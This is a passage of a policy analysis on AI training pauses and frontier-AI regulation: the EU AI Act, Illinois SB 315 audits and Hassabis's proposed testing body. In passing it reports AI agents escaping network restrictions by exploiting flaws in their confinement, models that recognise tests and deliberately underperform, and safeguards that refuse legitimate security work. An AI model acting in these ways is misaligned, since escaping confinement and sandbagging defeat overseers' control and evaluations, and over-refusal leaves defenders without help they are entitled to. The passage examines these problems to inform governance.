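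The policies were poor predictors of the summer's events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some of its RL environments for several weeks. Companies evidently will accept a short, partial pause without a binding promise. A binding promise would matter for a halt of many months, which neither company has tried.

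If AI automates research, even a short pause could leave a developer far behind its rivals. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. 80,000 Hours argues that if a rival's AI could do all of its research, a developer that paused for one month would fall several months of progress behind, and the gap would grow throughout the pause. AI cannot yet do all of a developer's research, but the possibility is a reason to agree on the terms of a pause early.

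### Calls to slow down together

By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, and pacing across the industry. It says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible. Each condition is hard to meet. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and a company can't easily prove that it isn't training something in secret.

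Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Outside evaluators could make a promise to pause more believable, and in the stag hunt a company mainly needs to believe that the others will pause too. But neither company promised to train its models more slowly.

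The US government could have supplied the missing agreement but has declined to. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His administration's refusal concerns a general slowdown. It had no objection to an individual delay, and a White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had informed it "voluntarily" of the plan to hold Astra back. It has also been willing to stop models itself, and forced Anthropic to switch off two in June.

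The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to an account republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill does not specify when anyone must use that ability. OpenAI already had it in July but did not get a warning in time.

### Whether time makes models safer

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety research takes time. If people keep building new generations of AI before they know how to control them, they will eventually build one they can't control, which he thinks could lead to human extinction. Having AI do the research would speed it up, but it would still take time. He therefore wants governments and companies to work now on the ability to slow AI development, even if they don't yet have enough evidence to justify using it.

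His argument depends on researchers using extra time to make AI safer. Events in 2026 support this for containment. OpenAI found and closed real escape routes during its September pause, and Anthropic removed faulty environments during its April freeze. The evidence is weaker for alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on most tests, despite a pause and a cancelled release between the two. But these delays lasted days or weeks, and alignment research could need years. The results show that short pauses help mainly with engineering problems that researchers already know how to fix.

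Someone also has to decide when a longer pause should end. One option is a checkpoint, where a developer continues until its model reaches a dangerous ability, then stops until the developer can show that the model is under control. This causes little delay if the evidence comes quickly. But a model that recognises tests can pass them without being safe, and someone could steal the model once it reaches the checkpoint.

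The alternative is a speed limit, such as a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power used to train one model. It takes effect before a dangerous model exists and needs no test of the model's intentions. But developers learn to get more from the same computing power, as Moonshot AI did when it nearly caught up with GPT-5, so a fixed ceiling could be out of date before it became law. A checkpoint seems better for dangers that testers can measure directly, such as the ability to build an exploit, and a speed limit for faults that a model might conceal.

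Carlsmith thinks some forms of restraint could be bad. His main worries are that an international slowdown could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, and that careful countries could lose ground to authoritarian ones. Progress held back during a pause might also arrive all at once when the pause ended. He rejects the view that safety researchers should abandon technical work and campaign only for a halt.

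### What delay costs

The strongest objection to slowing down is that people who would have benefited from a better model can't recover the lost time. If a month's pause delayed a drug by a month, and the drug would save 12,000 lives a year, 1,000 people would die who might have lived. It would be very hard to justify delaying many such drugs for a small reduction in risk.

That calculation assumes that the lack of a better model delayed the drug, but trials or factory construction may have delayed it instead. Pausing training also leaves existing models in use. 80,000 Hours argues that people have barely begun to exploit these models. If so, the 25 days of OpenAI's training pauses did patients very little harm. A ten-year halt could do more, because better models could by then have found drugs that present ones can't.

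For software defenders, too, the loss depends on what was limiting their work. A stronger model in October would mostly have added to open-source maintainers' backlog, but a company with staff ready to fix its own code could have used one immediately.

The objection politicians raise most readily is that their country would lose its advantage. An article in Mint makes the usual argument that, even if a pause were possible, the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to sustain one. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by roughly three to seven months, so 25 days is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. Giving up that much several times a year for no benefit would be too much, but a single delay of that length would leave most of the lead intact.

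There is no sign yet that OpenAI lost its place in the market by being cautious. Bloomberg reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had also slowed down that summer, so this doesn't show what happens when one company stops and its closest rival doesn't.

### Limiting what AI may operate

Luuk's proposal to restrict what AI systems may know and do, and not their intelligence, would avoid the whole dispute. In his simulations, an agent of intelligence $\beta$ picks the best available idea in a share $\beta$ of its attempts and chooses at random in the rest. If a fraction $r$ of the ideas are useful, each attempt finds a useful one with probability

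$$p = r + \beta(1-r)$$

When one idea in ten is useful, $p$ is 0.91 for an agent with $\beta$ at 0.9 and 0.19 for one with $\beta$ at 0.1, so the more intelligent agent finds the next useful idea about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage can't exceed a factor of 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels, however rare useful ideas become. Slow tests made a much bigger difference. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test required a physical experiment, compared with 9.4 in a purely digital setting. The physical search was also structured somewhat differently, so the delay may not account for the entire gap. Luuk concludes that requiring a slow physical step does more to contain a dangerous agent than making it less intelligent.

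The conclusion holds only if the agent can't get around the slow step. Luuk's model treats intelligence and permissions as separate quantities, but the agents of July and September increased what they could reach by finding faults in the systems meant to confine them, and a more capable agent finds more of these faults. Luuk accepts that an intelligent system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure, and says his protection is weakest in digital settings. Cyber work is almost entirely digital, so his argument is weakest for the models that prompted the pauses.

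His proposal is still close to what the developers did. OpenAI ended its September pause by taking its training environments offline, without making its models less intelligent, but it needed the pause to find the gaps in the boundary. It therefore makes more sense to restrict permissions during a pause than instead of one.

Isolating a model from real networks is also easier during training than afterwards. OpenAI can train a model on a simulated internet, although this loses some realism. But a hospital's security team trying to remove an intruder needs an agent that can reach the real network.

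## Audits, reporting duties and a standards body

The pauses of 2026 depended on two companies' choices, and the export order that took Fable 5 offline depended on what officials decided that week. With standing rules, developers know in advance what they must do. Observer argues that a company can plan around a demanding law more easily than around a power that officials may suddenly use. A hospital that relies on a model for its security has the same interest in knowing the rules.

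The EU has been able to enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US testing body that the industry would mostly fund.

| Rule | Developer's main duties | When | Who checks | Direct delay or loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
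| EU AI Act | Document the model and, if it is among the most advanced, test it, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Before and after release | The Commission's AI Office | None at release, but the Commission can restrict a model later |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents, hire an auditor | Report by the day of release, audit once a year | An independent auditor, then state officials | None at release |
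| Hassabis's proposal | Submit the model for testing | Up to 30 days before release | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days, and eventually no US market for models that fail |

A rule can also slow a release indirectly if a developer holds a model back to finish the required paperwork. Nobody appears to have measured such delays.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models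 must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations.

The AI Office usually starts by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can then demand changes, restrict access to the model or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, developers don't need its approval to launch.

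The AI Office sent its first requests within four weeks. Mätzler dates them 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

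The Office's unit for evaluating models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that the Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels may matter more than the number of inspectors, because OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs in May.

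European defenders can use a new model as soon as its developer offers it to them. They could lose access later if the Commission restricts the model, much as Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June. However, the Commission would be using a power that the law describes in advance.

The Act contains much less about models that a company uses only internally. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that some duties apply during development, but that internal tools never intended for sale are largely outside any formal regime. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test.

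### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on frontier models, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as SB 315's main addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes the same point, noting that the earlier laws generally rely on developers to assess and describe their own risks.

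The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a short report by the day of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its risk assessments in the release report and, from 2028, follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor. An existing system card can serve as the release report, so a developer that already publishes one should lose little time.

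The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the documents stay on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

This kind of audit checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework, not whether a model is safe. The developer writes the framework and chooses its danger thresholds, so a company that follows weak rules could pass while one that sometimes breaks strict rules could fail, which gives companies a reason to promise less. An audit could still have helped before the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor all internal tests, an auditor might have noticed that the company left some unmonitored.

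The duty to report incidents would probably have done less. Illinois counts an incident as critical in four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes harm (the law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage)
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
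- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries. Only the fourth description might fit, and only if the agents' escape from their network restrictions counted as deceiving OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI went public within two days of its first alert, faster than the 72-hour limit. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and such a summary might have drawn attention to the problem earlier.

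The penalties are small for companies of this size. The bill's earlier engrossed text set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General could seek them. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the $3 million fine. From 2027 large developers must also register with the state and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model there. Registration resembles a licence, but the state doesn't test anything first, and the engrossed text set the fine for failing to register at $1,000 a day.

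Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to WXXI News, relies on published safety plans and incident reports. A later federal rule could replace much of the Illinois law, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule that requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

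### Eleven leading models before the first audit

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. That period contains about 121 weeks, so the lead changed about once every seven weeks. From the signing of SB 315 to 1 January 2028, when the audit duty begins, is about 78 weeks:

$$\frac{78}{121/17} \approx 11$$

At the same pace, the lead will change about eleven times before any auditor has to start work. After that, it will change about seven times between annual audits. This count gives narrow and wide leads equal weight, so eleven changes do not mean eleven leaps in capability. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra arrived within five months of each other, and each led its developer to restrict access in a new way.

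Some duties will suffer much more than others from this delay. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed technical threshold gradually covers ordinary models from smaller firms as the frontier moves on. It can also miss dangerous ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If so, a result that takes $10^{26}$ operations in July 2026 will take about

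$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{1.5}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25}$$

by January 2028. A developer could match a model at the Illinois threshold with about a fifth of the computing and owe the state nothing. Illinois at least counts computing used for later training, such as reinforcement learning. Ball says that many earlier thresholds missed the first reasoning models because lawmakers had designed them before developers began relying on that stage.

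Audits, incident reports and liability go out of date more slowly because they refer to what a company is doing now or to harm that has occurred. An auditor in 2030 will check the framework in use that year, and a court can ask whether a developer took reasonable care by the standards of the time. But these duties also depend on definitions. If a company must report an incident only after someone is injured, the report comes too late to warn anyone about an earlier near miss.

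Mehta suggests thresholds that move with the industry, as some safety buffers in banking do. One of his measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

Here $C$ is effective training computation, $A$ is the model's autonomy and $R$ is its reach into other systems. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, with the industry's most autonomous or most widely deployed system scoring 1. As that leading system advances, an unchanged model scores lower and its developer faces lighter rules. A model in a sealed environment would score almost zero, so Mehta gives capable models a minimum value for reach. The Hugging Face breach supports that choice, because OpenAI had intended its agents to have no reach beyond the test.

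### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. According to Observer, the improvised handling of the June suspension convinced him that Washington needed a permanent structure.

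The new body would test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would cover foreign and open-weight models, but not models below the frontier.

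Hassabis wants the body to classify a model as frontier by its benchmark scores rather than by a fixed computing threshold. The body would update the tests about every quarter, a period in which the lead changes about twice. A computing threshold may be harder to evade, because a developer can't easily hide a large training run from its own auditor. Mehta cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Hassabis also wants the body to develop private tests, which would make it harder to train a model specifically for them but would not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

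If developers kept training during reviews, a 30-day review before every release would set the public frontier back by one month, and the delay would not grow with each model. That month could still matter to defenders, because a four-month head start would shrink to three if rival developers kept working during the review. In the earlier invented example, defenders would then repair 50% of systems instead of 60% under narrow access, and 75% instead of 84% under wide access. The loss would be smaller if rivals depended on copying the model's answers, since they could not begin until its release. The body could also avoid much of the loss by letting selected defenders use the model while testing continued.

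The body could coordinate a slowdown if its members thought one necessary. That could assure each company that its rivals would slow down too, which voluntary pauses did not do. It would also give an organisation funded by the developers a good deal of power over their smaller competitors.

Fortune (2026) reported that the heads of Microsoft and its AI division, among others, supported the plan. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan in July.

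In late September, six companies signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. It might still bring auditors into these companies more than a year before Illinois requires audits.

### Licensing or private certification

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a stricter system than Hassabis does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his preferred regulator as a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day. In a passage quoted by Coin Insider, Amodei writes that the release of a model that falls short should be "blocked or reversed". Outside auditors would test models above a computing threshold for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control and the ability to automate AI research.

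The case for requiring a licence before release is that some releases can't be reversed. If a later audit finds a problem with an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and fining the developer doesn't stop an epidemic. The case is weaker for a hosted model that mainly raises cyber risks, because the provider can withdraw the model within hours and defenders lose time waiting for approval.

Ball objects to giving one government agency this power, partly because professions threatened by AI could lobby it for rules that protect their work. Doctors, lawyers and teachers could all press a general AI regulator to require that a licensed person review each answer. An agency limited to catastrophes would be harder to use in this way, although legislators could widen its remit later. Ball also doubts that governments will pay for the skills and technology they need. He cites the Commerce Department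 bureau that enforces chip controls, which has worked with old computer systems and too little money even though both parties support its task. This worry is reasonable, given that the EU's unit has 36 people.

He proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. A developer that met a body's standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users caused with its models. The bodies would compete on cost and method. They would examine the whole company, including its internal systems and frequent small updates.

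This arrangement could help defenders. A developer that fears being sued over an attacker's misuse has a reason to refuse any request that looks like part of an attack, including requests from defenders, and legal protection would weaken that reason. But a hospital harmed by such misuse could no longer recover its losses from a certified developer. The certifying bodies might also compete by being lenient, since the developers they judge would be their customers. Ball wants government oversight to prevent this, but he has no equally good answer for a reckless developer that sees little risk of a lawsuit and never joins the scheme.

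California legislators have proposed parts of this design. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state authorise private bodies to issue certificates that give developers some protection in court. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would create a state system for enrolling auditors and reporting misconduct. Illinois also needs a similar system, because its law requires "demonstrated competence" in an occupation that barely exists yet.

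### Whether governments can verify compliance

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that any regulator can control who develops frontier AI. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count the material, but a model's weights can be sent across the world in seconds, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Koonin adds that a company could respond to strict supervision by moving abroad or publishing its weights. He concludes that rules that slow only Western developers would give the lead in frontier AI to governments with different values.

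Frontier training is easier to detect than this suggests. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellite images can identify major data centres, though not what runs inside them. Ball observes that only a few firms build frontier models and that the chips they need are among the hardest goods to make. Koonin's remark that a credit card and a cloud account are enough holds for a capable model, but not for a leading one. A company that moved abroad would still have to follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and Hassabis's plan would give the United States the same leverage.

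That leverage does not work on models whose weights anyone can download, and in that case Koonin's argument is hard to answer. Licensing American developers would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

He has few objections to audits. He wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, test results and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He warns that such duties can turn into "compliance theater". An auditor with access to a company's internal systems can see things that satellites can't, so a national audit law doesn't depend on solving international verification.

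### Whether anyone must measure the harm to defenders

Neither Illinois nor Hassabis's proposal requires developers to measure how often their safeguards refuse legitimate security work, and the EU duties that the Commission describes concern the harm that models may cause. The closest provision is in Illinois, where a developer's report on a new model must list any general restrictions on its use. Anthropic could satisfy it by stating that Fable 5 blocks dual-use cyber work, without counting the maintainers it blocked or the time they lost.

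A developer can therefore face a penalty for understating a danger but not for blocking too much. Illinois law reduces this imbalance slightly by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, such as a published attack that a developer explains to an incident responder. The other source cannot be an AI model of the same general kind, so Anthropic's argument in June that several other models could do what Fable 5 had done would not have qualified.

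Defenders may not learn much from the incident reports either. Illinois keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, the first by January 2029. Officials may pass individual reports to other agencies but don't have to. Mehta proposes that a government coordinator send each report to a group of specialists in the relevant danger, such as cyber attacks or biology, with countermeasures prepared in advance. He notes that neither of the two federal agencies he suggests for this role has a mandate to require such reports.

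An auditor could measure refusals without much difficulty by running a test like the one by Saebo and colleagues each year. The developer would have to publish results for both safe and risky requests, because otherwise it could reduce refusals by helping everyone. It could also report how long applicants wait for verified access and how many it rejects. A developer could put these measurements in its Illinois framework now, but the state could then fine it for failing to carry them out, so a cautious company may wait until a law requires them of its competitors too.
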